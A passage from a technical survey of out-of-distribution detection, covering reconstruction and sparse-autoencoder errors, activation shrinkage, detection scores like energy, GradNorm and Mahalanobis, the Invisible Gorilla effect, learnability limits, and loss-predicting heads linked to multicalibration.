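A detector can also test reconstruction with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to an input, has the model remove it and compares the result with the original. The more noise it adds, the more information the model has to fill in. Almost any image comes back intact if the detector adds very little noise, but even a familiar image comes back as a different one if it adds a great deal. A variant in which the model fills in masked parts of the image did little better than chance in Yang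 and colleagues' label-blindness tests.

Reconstruction error can also have the wrong sign. The table returns to the model of 100 numbers with variance 1. The autoencoder keeps 50 of the 100 directions, and the denoiser makes its best guess in one step after someone adds noise with a variance of 1:

| Average score | Familiar (variance 1) | Variance 0.25 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length compared with familiar data, in nats | 0 | −37.5 | +150 |
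| Autoencoder's total squared error | 50 | 12.5 | 200 |
| Denoiser's total squared error | 50 | 31.3 | 125 |

All three scores fall for the quieter data and rise for the louder data. A real diffusion model takes many steps, so the last row shows only that denoising doesn't automatically remove the problem.

### Networks that decode their own activations

An autoencoder is normally separate from the network whose errors matter. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) instead trains a classifier together with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the activations at every layer. The training loss combines the classification error with the average reconstruction error. The reconstruction term discourages the classifier from discarding information, which would otherwise lead to feature collapse.

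The decoded images can show what a layer has lost. In one example, the classifier wrongly labeled a man as not wearing a hat, and the hat disappeared in images decoded from successive layers.

Their detector doesn't use the reconstruction error, however. It decodes the activations of a randomly chosen layer into an image, feeds that image back into the classifier and repeats the process several times. Different choices of layers lead to different predictions, and the entropy of these votes is the uncertainty score. For a classifier of celebrity photographs, Wu and colleagues left out everyone with a particular attribute during training, then tested whether the score could detect them:

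| Attribute left out | Decoded activations | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Blond hair | 0.593 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
| Bald | 0.615 | 0.502 | 0.503 |

These AUROCs are better than chance but far too low for reliable detection. On the same photographs, the score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.692, against 0.657 for dropout. Dropout did better on simpler images, where it detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.888 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, compared with 0.812 for the decoded activations. Unlike dropout, decoding didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on any of the three datasets. The results support training a network to keep more information, but they don't show whether a high reconstruction error marks an unfamiliar input.

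### What a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the reconstruction test to activations instead of inputs. It is a second network that approximates an activation vector x from a trained model as a sum x̂ of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Its error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. Like a probe, an SAE reads only information from inside the model but has its own trained weights.

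Much of this error is systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 150,000 tokens to fit a linear formula that predicts the squared size of the error from the activation, then tested it on 97,000 other tokens. The formula typically explained 70–95% of the variation, though less in the first and last few layers. Predictions of the error vector itself explained less of the variation, 15–72%.

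Larger SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs gained features. So a high error is not just an accident of how one SAE was trained. But Engels and colleagues measured this on ordinary text, where some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. A detector has to distinguish this normal variation from error caused by unfamiliar input.

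A single percentage for an SAE's error can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the error along one dominant direction from the error in the rest. If the dominant direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, a total error of 2% means that the SAE misses 20% of the variance in the other directions. A score that divides the error by the size of the activation would likewise make a change in those directions look small.

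In one measurement, SAE reconstruction error rose slightly on unfamiliar text. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. Such long documents were new to the SAEs but not to Llama 3.1, the language model whose activations they reconstruct. Llama 3.1 can handle far longer texts. SAE error may therefore reflect the SAE's training data rather than the model's.

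Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this confusion by training a small language model and its SAEs on the same text, a collection of simple stories that should contain no typos. They then added typos and calculated an energy score for each passage:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. The first term rises when the SAE rebuilds an activation badly, and the second when rare features are active. The AUROCs for separating altered passages from clean ones were:

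| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The average energy was 528 on clean stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. Suresh and colleagues report that the reconstruction error rose on the poetry and on Shakespeare too, but these figures don't show how well it would detect them by itself. As printed, the formula makes the first term about 1 for a typical training token, so almost all of the 528 would come from the second term. (Their code may scale the two differently.)

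The effect was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data surely contained typos. Its average energy rose from 772 to 859 when 80% of words had typos, and the energies of clean and altered passages overlapped more. A model can evidently lose accuracy on a familiar kind of input, since typos in only 5% of words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

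Other SAE detectors also rely on the features rather than the error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) report in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that input very unlike normal text, such as random noise, activates many more features. Their theory assumes an SAE that keeps at most a fixed number of features per input, so the increase would have to appear in the count before that limit is applied. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) don't use the decoder after training. They compare an image's active features with the average pattern for the class that the classifier predicted. For images from unknown classes, this gave an average AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer and 0.896 with an older type of network.

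*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports good reconstruction on out-of-distribution images for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. Zhou (2022), cited by Bouman and Heskes, found that unfamiliar data can produce smaller activations than familiar data, which may explain this. If an activation vector and its reconstruction error both shrink by half, the squared error falls to a quarter. An unfamiliar input can then have a lower error than a familiar one, just as the house numbers took fewer bits than the animals. A detector therefore needs to compare an input's error with the error expected from a familiar input of similar size and complexity.

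## How activations change on unfamiliar inputs, and detectors built on the change

When activations shrink, less of the input reaches the last layer, and this changes the network's answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less familiar, the outputs of many networks drifted towards a single answer, whatever the input showed. That answer was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

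f* = the constant f with the lowest average loss, (1/N) Σ loss(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels. For a classifier, the best constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of those labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin images and product reviews, and tested each network on shifted data, such as sketches instead of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell its examples from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The trend appeared with three loss functions, and in both transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images.

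The product reviews are weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. They did this to enlarge the shift, but networks tend to be less confident about their errors anyway.

To find out why the outputs drift, Kang and colleagues examined the activations of networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A layer's weight matrix responds strongly to some directions of the representation φ and hardly at all to others. If the columns of V are the strong directions, the share of the representation that lies along them is

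‖Vᵀφ‖² / ‖φ‖²

This share was lower for rotated digits and noisy photographs than for familiar images. For example, weights that pass on only the first of two numbers turn (3, 1) into 3 and (1, 3) into 1, although the two vectors are equally long. In the later layers, representations of unfamiliar images were shorter than those of familiar ones, and the difference grew from layer to layer.

Each layer also adds constants, called biases. As the part of the signal that depends on the input shrinks, the biases make up more of the output. When the researchers replaced the representation near the end of the network with zeros, so that only the biases were left, the output closely matched the best constant guess.

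They also prove a theorem about a simplified kind of deep network. Training it with very small steps produces weight matrices that pass on little more than a single direction, and an input that misses this direction at any layer produces a small output. The theorem doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs miss this direction, which remains a hypothesis supported by the measurements.

The hypothesis fails for some inputs. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to cause errors, the activations became larger instead of smaller and the outputs moved away from the constant, possibly because an attack pushes the representation towards the directions in which the weights respond most. The same happened without an attack in a network that estimates ages from photographs. Adding speckled noise to the faces moved its outputs further from the constant and raised its age estimates, whereas blurring the faces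 moved the outputs towards the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs like the noisy photographs are the dangerous ones, because they contain something the network uses as evidence.

When a network's output on an unfamiliar input drifts to the best constant guess, that output can still be confident. If 95% of the lesions in a training set are benign, the best constant guess is "benign" with 95% confidence, so a network that had lost all information about an unfamiliar lesion would still give a confident diagnosis.

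Kang and colleagues propose choosing the loss so that the best constant guess is a cautious action. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without seeing the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant guess favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which could not abstain, kept answering and lost points.

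This is a weak comparison, though. With these rewards, a calibrated classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%. Kang and colleagues tested such a threshold only as an upper bound, after calibrating the classifier on the unfamiliar data. They say their method probably doesn't match the best existing ones.

### Why confidence can also grow without limit

In 2019 Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that a network's confidence can approach 100% far from its training data. Their theorem covers networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number t. Along the way, units switch on or off, but only finitely many times. After the last switch, the network is linear:

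logits = t·a + b

where a and b are fixed lists of numbers. The gap between the two largest logits then grows in proportion to t, so the largest probability approaches 1. The only exception is an exact tie between classes for the largest number in a.

A classifier with three classes shows both effects. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give the top class a probability of 0.67. If the logits shrink to a tenth of their size, the probability falls to 0.37, close to the 0.33 of a random guess. If they grow tenfold, it rises above 0.999.

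The theorem and the experiments are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues kept the pattern and increased its size without limit, while Kang and colleagues changed the pattern but mostly kept the values in their usual range. Pixel values in a photograph can't grow without limit because every pixel has a maximum brightness, but other data have no such cap. For example, a blood test result entered in the wrong unit can be 1,000 times too high, and a network may respond to it with near-certainty.

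### Sparser activations on harder questions

Shrinking is not the only change researchers have measured. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied how evenly a language model spreads its activation over the last hidden state, the vector from which it predicts the next token. Their main measure is Top-k energy, the share of the vector's summed squares that comes from the largest k% of its entries:

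S = (Σ hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (Σ hᵢ² over all entries)

For a vector of one 3 and nine 1s, the Top-10% energy is 9/18, or 50%. If all ten numbers were equal, it would be 10%. A high value means that a few entries dominate, which Jin and colleagues call a sparse representation. Multiplying the whole vector by 0.1 doesn't change the value, so this measure can't detect the shrinking that Kang and colleagues found.

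The researchers made tasks harder in four ways:

- **Reasoning:** they compared five levels of problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions that ends at competition level.
- **Answer choices:** they added five or ten wrong options to questions that already had ten options.
- **Conflicting knowledge:** they gave the model a text that contradicted what it had learned in training.
- **Context length:** they surrounded the same question with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of text.

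Average sparsity rose with difficulty in all four cases. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between sparsity and a problem's difficulty level in MATH-500 had an absolute value above 0.89 on all three measures.

The effect is far weaker for single inputs, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The high correlation seems to be between the five difficulty levels and the average sparsity at each level, and averaging removes most of the variation between problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger collection, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% energy, apparently calculated across individual problems, was only 0.13 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion. If both quantities were normally distributed, a detector that used sparsity to pick the harder of two random problems would be right 54% of the time with the larger model and 59% with the smaller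 one.

The paper also reports p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B, but it tested 10,000 problems, enough for a correlation of about 0.23 to produce such a value. So the p-values are good evidence that the trend is real, but it could still be weak. The trend also depends on the layer, and at the eighth layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, harder problems had slightly less sparse representations.

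Difficulty is also not the same as unfamiliarity, although the paper's title refers to distribution shift. A competition problem may resemble thousands of others in the training data and still be hard, while an easy question in an odd format may be new. One of the experiments separates the two better than the rest. The researchers asked a model what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put different texts before the question:

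| Text before the question | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|
| A true sentence about bananas | 0.572 |
| A true sentence about the capital of Canada | 0.582 |
| A false sentence about bananas | 0.598 |
| The single word "Promotion" | 0.760 |

These are averages over many questions of this type. The question stays the same between conditions, so the strange opening word tests unfamiliarity better than a harder problem would. However, one word is also much shorter than a sentence, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the jump is due to length.

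To see how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities, then tested whether the models could recall those facts and derive new ones using rules. After 2,500 steps, the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, was 81% accurate on the training facts, 63% on the easier new facts and 38% on the harder ones. Across the same three groups, Top-5% energy rose slightly, from 29.6% to 29.8% to 30.1%. Smaller models showed no consistent pattern.

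These differences are tiny compared with the changes during training. In a longer run, the Top-5% energy on training examples rose from about 27.5% to 31.8%, then fell back to 27.8% while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as the model selecting useful features and the fall as the model spreading familiar information over more of the vector. In their view, activations on unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because the model never finished learning those inputs.

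The toy runs only partly support this account. The harder new facts needed shorter rules than the easier ones, and they were hard because several answers could be valid. So their extra sparsity may reflect ambiguity rather than distance from the training data. The paper's mathematical explanation also attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay, but the paper reports using none to train the toy models.

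### Turning activations into a score

Most detectors for a single trained network turn one of these changes into a number. The simplest uses the largest softmax probability and flags inputs for which it is low. A second common score is the energy, which is unrelated to Top-k energy:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

where z_k is the logit for class k. Familiar inputs should have low (strongly negative) energy. The energy contains information that softmax removes. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5.

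GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient, compares the network's probabilities with a uniform guess over the K classes and takes the gradient of the difference. For the weights of the last layer, its size works out to

(Σ |φⱼ|) × (Σ |p_k − 1/K|)

The first factor is the total size of the last hidden layer's activations, and the second is how far the probabilities are from uniform. Unfamiliar inputs should have a low score.

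The next table gives these scores for the earlier three-class example. We assume that the last layer has no biases, and that the activations add up to 10 in the middle row and change in proportion to the logits.

| Logits | Largest probability | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.37 | −1.2 | 0.07 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | −2.4 | 6.6 |
| (20, 10, 0) | above 0.999 | −20.0 | 133 |

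If the middle row is a typical familiar input, all three scores would flag the shrunken logits that Kang and colleagues observed, with GradNorm separating them most sharply. But all three would miss the inflated logits that Hein and colleagues described, rating them as more familiar than the familiar input.

Distance scores avoid this because they compare the representation with where the training data lie. The Mahalanobis score is

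the smallest value, over classes c, of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average representation of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training data spread around those averages. A representation that shrinks towards zero and one that grows tenfold can both end up far from every class centre. Suppose the training data have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.25 in another. Moving 3 units from the centre adds 9/9 = 1 to the score in the wide direction and 9/0.25 = 36 in the narrow one. A related method skips the averages and uses the distance to the nearest training examples.

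The residual score looks only at what lies outside the main directions of the training data:

‖(I − VVᵀ)(φ − μ)‖

Here V holds the main directions and μ is the overall average. If V contains only the wide direction from the last example, moving 3 units along it scores 0 and moving 3 units in the narrow direction scores 3. The score therefore has the same weakness as the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder.

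Sensitivity scores change the input and record the response. A method called ODIN shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x))

It then divides the logits for x′ by a constant, the temperature, and uses the largest softmax probability. The method is based on the observation that shifting the input to x′ tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

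### Results on near and far inputs

These scores detect obviously different images much better than subtly different ones. Anthony and colleagues, whose classifiers lost accuracy on inked skin lesions, tested 40 detection methods on unfamiliar objects in medical and industrial images. Detection was almost perfect for colour charts, which doctors place next to a lesion, if they covered more than a tenth of the picture. This was true whatever the chart's colour, so the researchers left these images out of the comparison.

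The best of the 40 methods had an AUROC of 0.97 for smaller charts in colours resembling a lesion. For ink in colours unlike a lesion, a near-OOD change, the best AUROC was only 0.75. So the detectors were weak on inputs that had made the networks less accurate.

The industrial images show how much the ranking of the scores depends on the test. The networks had learned to recognise defects in pills or metal nuts, and the unfamiliar images had ink on them. "Similar" means that the ink had a colour close to that of the object:

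| Score | Pills, similar ink | Pills, other ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Residual | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the five on pills but the worst on metal nuts with dissimilar ink, where it did worse than guessing, so the pill results would have been a poor basis for choosing a score for the nuts.

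All these figures are also optimistic. Many of the methods have settings, such as which layer to read, and Anthony and colleagues used the test results to choose the best setting separately for each type of unfamiliar object. A developer can't do this without knowing which unfamiliar objects the network will encounter.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues report that a foreign object was easier to detect when its colour resembled the part of the image that the network uses for its task. This is an exception to the usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect as they become more like the training data. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. Later studies found that people are more likely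 to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

The study covered seven benchmarks, three network designs and 3,795 combinations of method and setting. For skin lesions, the researchers sorted ink and colour charts by how close their average colour was to that of the lesions. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other inks. GradNorm had AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.72.

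Across both ink and charts, the average gap was 7.1 percentage points for methods that read hidden layers and 1.5 points for those that rely on the output or the layer just before it. In the study's results table, the hidden-layer methods had an average gap of about 12 points for ink but only 2 for charts, while the output-based methods had gaps of about 1 point for ink and 2 for charts. So on skin images, the difference between the two groups comes entirely from the ink.

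The dataset had only 22 images with red ink and no other colour, against 947 charts in similar colours. The paper gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the difference between red and green ink under the Mahalanobis score. But that test compares 25 trained networks on the same few images, so it shows that the result holds across training runs, not that it would hold for other photographs. Results on the industrial images also suggest a larger gap for hidden-layer methods, but those two benchmarks had only 16 and 18 images with ink.

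Two experiments provide better evidence that colour itself matters. In the first, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, turning the red, orange and yellow ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. The lesion-coloured charts were still easier to detect, by an average of about 4 points for the hidden-layer methods.

The other experiment changed the X-rays instead of the foreign object. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an AUROC 6.3% lower at the dark end of the range. They then trained new networks on the same X-rays with the hearts darkened. For these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC was 4.3% lower at the bright end.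 Since the squares were the same in both cases, the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to the variance of the representations. They found that the training data tend to vary a lot along the directions that distinguish similar from dissimilar colours (a rank correlation of 0.47). The Mahalanobis score divides by that variance, so even a large change of colour adds little to the score, like the move in the wide direction in the earlier example.

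That explains why black ink's colour doesn't worsen its score, but not why red ink should score worse than black. The network's weights may respond strongly to anything coloured like a lesion, though the study doesn't test this. If so, red ink would produce large and unusual activations, while the signal from black ink would fade in later layers, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

To reduce the effect, the researchers removed the five directions most sensitive to colour before calculating the score. They found these directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, where it narrowed the gap for several methods. The correction requires labelled examples of unfamiliar objects in different colours, so someone has to suspect in advance that colour is a problem. Randomly changing the colours of training images helped some methods and hurt others, and strong changes lowered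 accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

At some layers of the same network, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black, so a study that tested only one of those layers would have missed the bias.

### When no rule can work for every unfamiliar distribution

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no single method, including any score not yet found, can work in every case. They define a set of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one, and a set of rules the detector may use. Detection is learnable if some training method, using only familiar data, approaches the best available rule in every situation as the amount of data grows.

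Their first impossibility theorems allow any pair of distributions, including pairs that overlap. To see why overlap is a problem, suppose familiar lesions have diameters spread evenly between 0 and 1 centimetre. Unfamiliar lesions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 centimetres in clinic A, and between 0.5 and 1 in clinic B. The best rule for clinic A treats small lesions as suspicious, while the best rule for clinic B treats large ones as suspicious. Each has an AUROC of 0.75 in its own clinic.

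The training data are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the rules. A compromise between the rules doesn't help either. An equal mixture of the two clinics' unfamiliar lesions has exactly the same distribution as the familiar ones, so any rule has an AUROC of 0.5 on that mixture. This is the average of the rule's AUROCs in the two clinics, so a rule that reaches 0.75 in one clinic must score 0.25 in the other.

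Fang and colleagues next prove that even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar, detection can be impossible when the set of rules is limited. They measure the set's size by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Unfamiliar inputs may lie in any of the gaps between familiar ones, and a limited set of rules can't separate the two in every such arrangement.

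For AUROC, the theorem applies if the number of possible inputs is at least

(28d + 14) log(14d + 7)

where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the rules make between pairs of inputs. With d = 10, about 1,470 possible inputs are enough. Digital images the size of those in CIFAR-10 are finite in number, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them. A network would need an absurdly large VC dimension to escape the theorem.

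Fang and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many inputs, and familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, detection is learnable for AUROC exactly when the set of rules includes a perfect one for every situation. In practice, this requires an enormous set of rules.

Restricting the distributions is more useful. A developer has only a few training sets, so Fang and colleagues consider a finite number of familiar distributions. If the inputs also lie within fixed limits, detection is learnable, in terms of average loss, exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is nearly the best available both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that could occur with it.

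Suppose all the unfamiliar images a clinic will receive contain ink or rulers, and familiar images never do. The condition can then hold, because flagging any image with ink or a ruler works for both kinds. The condition fails for the two clinics with unusual lesion sizes, because each needs a rule that is wrong for the other.

These theorems rule out a general-purpose detector whose developer makes no assumption, explicit or implicit, about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. They concern the worst case, so they don't show that detectors usually fail. The unfamiliar inputs a clinic receives, for example, are not chosen to defeat its software. A learnable detector may still be useless, because if a developer allows only one rule, training trivially finds the best one available, however bad it is.

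### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues, who gave the example of the cat-dog classifier shown an airplane, argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. A low softmax probability means that the network doesn't clearly favor any of the classes it knows. A large distance means that the input's features are unusual among those the network learned for telling those classes apart. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different distribution. They argue that this mismatch remains if researchers combine the two types of score, use larger models or more data, measure epistemic uncertainty, or even train with sample outliers.

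The experiments give this argument some support. The age-guessing network responded to noise as it would to wrinkles, so its activations grew even though the images were plainly abnormal. On X-rays, how well the same squares were detected varied with the brightness of the hearts in the training images, although that brightness is irrelevant to whether a square belongs in an X-ray.

A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually occur together. Kang and colleagues found such a link in eight datasets, but it has known exceptions, including inputs that activate features the network relies on. A developer can use the link where tests have confirmed it without assuming that it will hold for untested kinds of input.

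Another answer is that a doctor mainly needs to know whether the diagnosis is wrong, and doubt between benign and malignant is relevant to that. This defends the softmax score as a way to detect wrong diagnoses rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the score detected wrong diagnoses poorly in Anthony and Kamnitsas's breast ultrasound test.

Training with sample outliers is the hardest case for Li, Lu and colleagues' argument, because it teaches the network to separate familiar inputs from others. But the samples have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later. Five of the 40 methods in the Invisible Gorilla study change how the network trains, and two of those use CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles as sample outliers. None of the five had an AUROC above 0.73 on real colour charts, while several scores calculated from an ordinary network's hidden layers exceeded 0.9. The photographs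 evidently did little to help the networks detect a colour chart beside a lesion.

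## When a network can predict its own loss

A developer can train a detector on a network's own mistakes instead of showing the network sample outliers. A common design adds a second output, or head, that learns to predict the loss of the main answer. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in photographs, has a head that estimates how well each outline overlaps the true one. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that such a head can add something to the model's probabilities only if those probabilities are wrong in a way that the head's information would help correct.

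### Loss predictors and the self-estimate

A loss predictor is a function that estimates the loss a model will incur on an input, before anyone has seen the label. Take a label y that is either 1 or 0, a model that gives a probability p that y is 1, and the squared loss (y − p)². The model's own probability already implies an estimate of this loss. If p is right, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise, which averages

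p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The self-estimate of loss depends on the loss function. For the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong answers, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the self-estimate as the smaller of p and 1 − p.

A loss predictor's advantage is the amount by which its mean squared error, as an estimate of the loss, is lower than that of the self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues rank loss predictors by the information they receive:

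- **Prediction only:** the loss predictor receives p and nothing else.
- **Input-aware:** it also receives the input.
- **Internal representation:** it also receives the model's activations.
- **External representation:** it also receives something the model doesn't have, such as another model's activations. This is outside information.

### Two groups of lesions

Suppose a classifier gives every lesion in two equally large groups a 90% probability of being benign. In group 1, 90% of the lesions are benign, but in group 2 only 50% are. A benign lesion has a loss of 0.1² = 0.01 and a malignant one a loss of 0.9² = 0.81. The average loss is 0.09 in group 1 and 0.41 in group 2, but the self-estimate is 0.09 in both because it assumes that 90% of the lesions are benign.

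A head that can tell the groups apart can learn to output 0.41 for group 2. But the same information would let the classifier answer 0.5 for that group, which reduces the loss to 0.25. The table adds a third classifier, which answers 0.7 for everyone:

| Probability of "benign" | Self-estimate | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both groups | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
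| 0.7 for both groups | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for group 1, 0.5 for group 2 | 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The classifier in the first row isn't calibrated, because only 70% of the lesions it scores at 0.9 are benign. A loss predictor that receives only p can detect this and output 0.25 for every lesion. The classifier in the second row is calibrated, so a loss predictor that receives only p has no advantage over it. A head that can tell the two groups apart still has an advantage, because their true losses are 0.13 and 0.29.

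### Multicalibration

The second classifier fails a stricter standard called multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup that a given class of tests can identify. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. These patients make up too little of the data to have much effect on the overall calibration error.

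Formally, a test c assigns each input a number between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest absolute value, over all tests in the class, of

the average of c · (y − p)

For the classifier that always answers 0.7, let c be 1 in group 2 and 0 in group 1. The average is then half of (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.1, so the error is at least 0.1. A richer class of tests makes the requirement harder to meet. If no test in the class can separate the two groups, this classifier passes.

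### Why the two problems are equivalent

For a label of 0 or 1, the squared loss satisfies

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the error of the self-estimate, and the right side is the error of the prediction multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. Information that helps predict one error therefore helps predict the other, unless the factor is zero.

In the first row of the table, a good loss head outputs 0.32 more than the self-estimate for group 2. The factor at p = 0.9 is −0.8. Dividing 0.32 by −0.8 gives −0.4, so the probability should have been 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A developer could make this correction using only the two heads' outputs.

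Gollakota and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a whole class of loss predictors. From each one they build a test, by taking the difference δ between the loss predictor and the self-estimate and multiplying it by 1 − 2p. Then

½ · (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

For the upper bound, the class must also include blends of each loss predictor with the self-estimate. The proof has two steps:

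1. The advantage of a loss predictor is at most twice the average of δ(1 − 2p)(y − p). So a loss predictor with an advantage of α comes with a test that exposes a multicalibration error of at least α/2.
2. If that average is β, adding β·δ to the self-estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β².

The theorem covers other losses that reward accurate probabilities, with a different factor in place of 1 − 2p. Gollakota and colleagues also prove that a single model can be multicalibrated for a broad family of losses at once. Its self-estimates then predict each loss about as well as a separate loss head would.

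The bounds are loose. A largest advantage of 0.01 is compatible with a multicalibration error anywhere between 0.005 and 0.1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that abstain on some inputs and describes the two quantities as of "similar magnitude", which is true only loosely.

If users care about wrong answers rather than squared loss, a correction can also help by improving the classifier's choice of when to abstain. Suppose it may abstain on half of all lesions. If it predicts 0.9 for every lesion, it has to choose that half at random, and 30% of its remaining answers are wrong. Changing the prediction to 0.5 for group 2 lets it abstain on that group instead, which lowers the error rate to 10%. The correction doesn't improve the diagnoses within group 2, since either answer there is wrong half the time.

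### What a useful warning means for a two-headed network

If the main head and the loss head take the same representation as input, and the loss head predicts the loss clearly better than the self-estimate does, then the representation contains information about the label that the main head does not use. The same reasoning applies to probes that predict from a language model's activations whether its answer is correct. If the network used this information fully, it would not need a second head, because its own probability would already give the best available estimate of its loss.

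The theorem doesn't guarantee that using the unused information will help much. An advantage of 0.05 implies only that some correction lowers the average squared loss by at least about 0.0006. In the two-group example, where a perfect head has an advantage of about 0.05, the loss actually falls by 0.08.

A loss head can still help during training by showing where the main head needs to improve. Gollakota and colleagues compare this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. If training succeeded perfectly, the second network could do no better than chance, but the first would not have reached that point without it.

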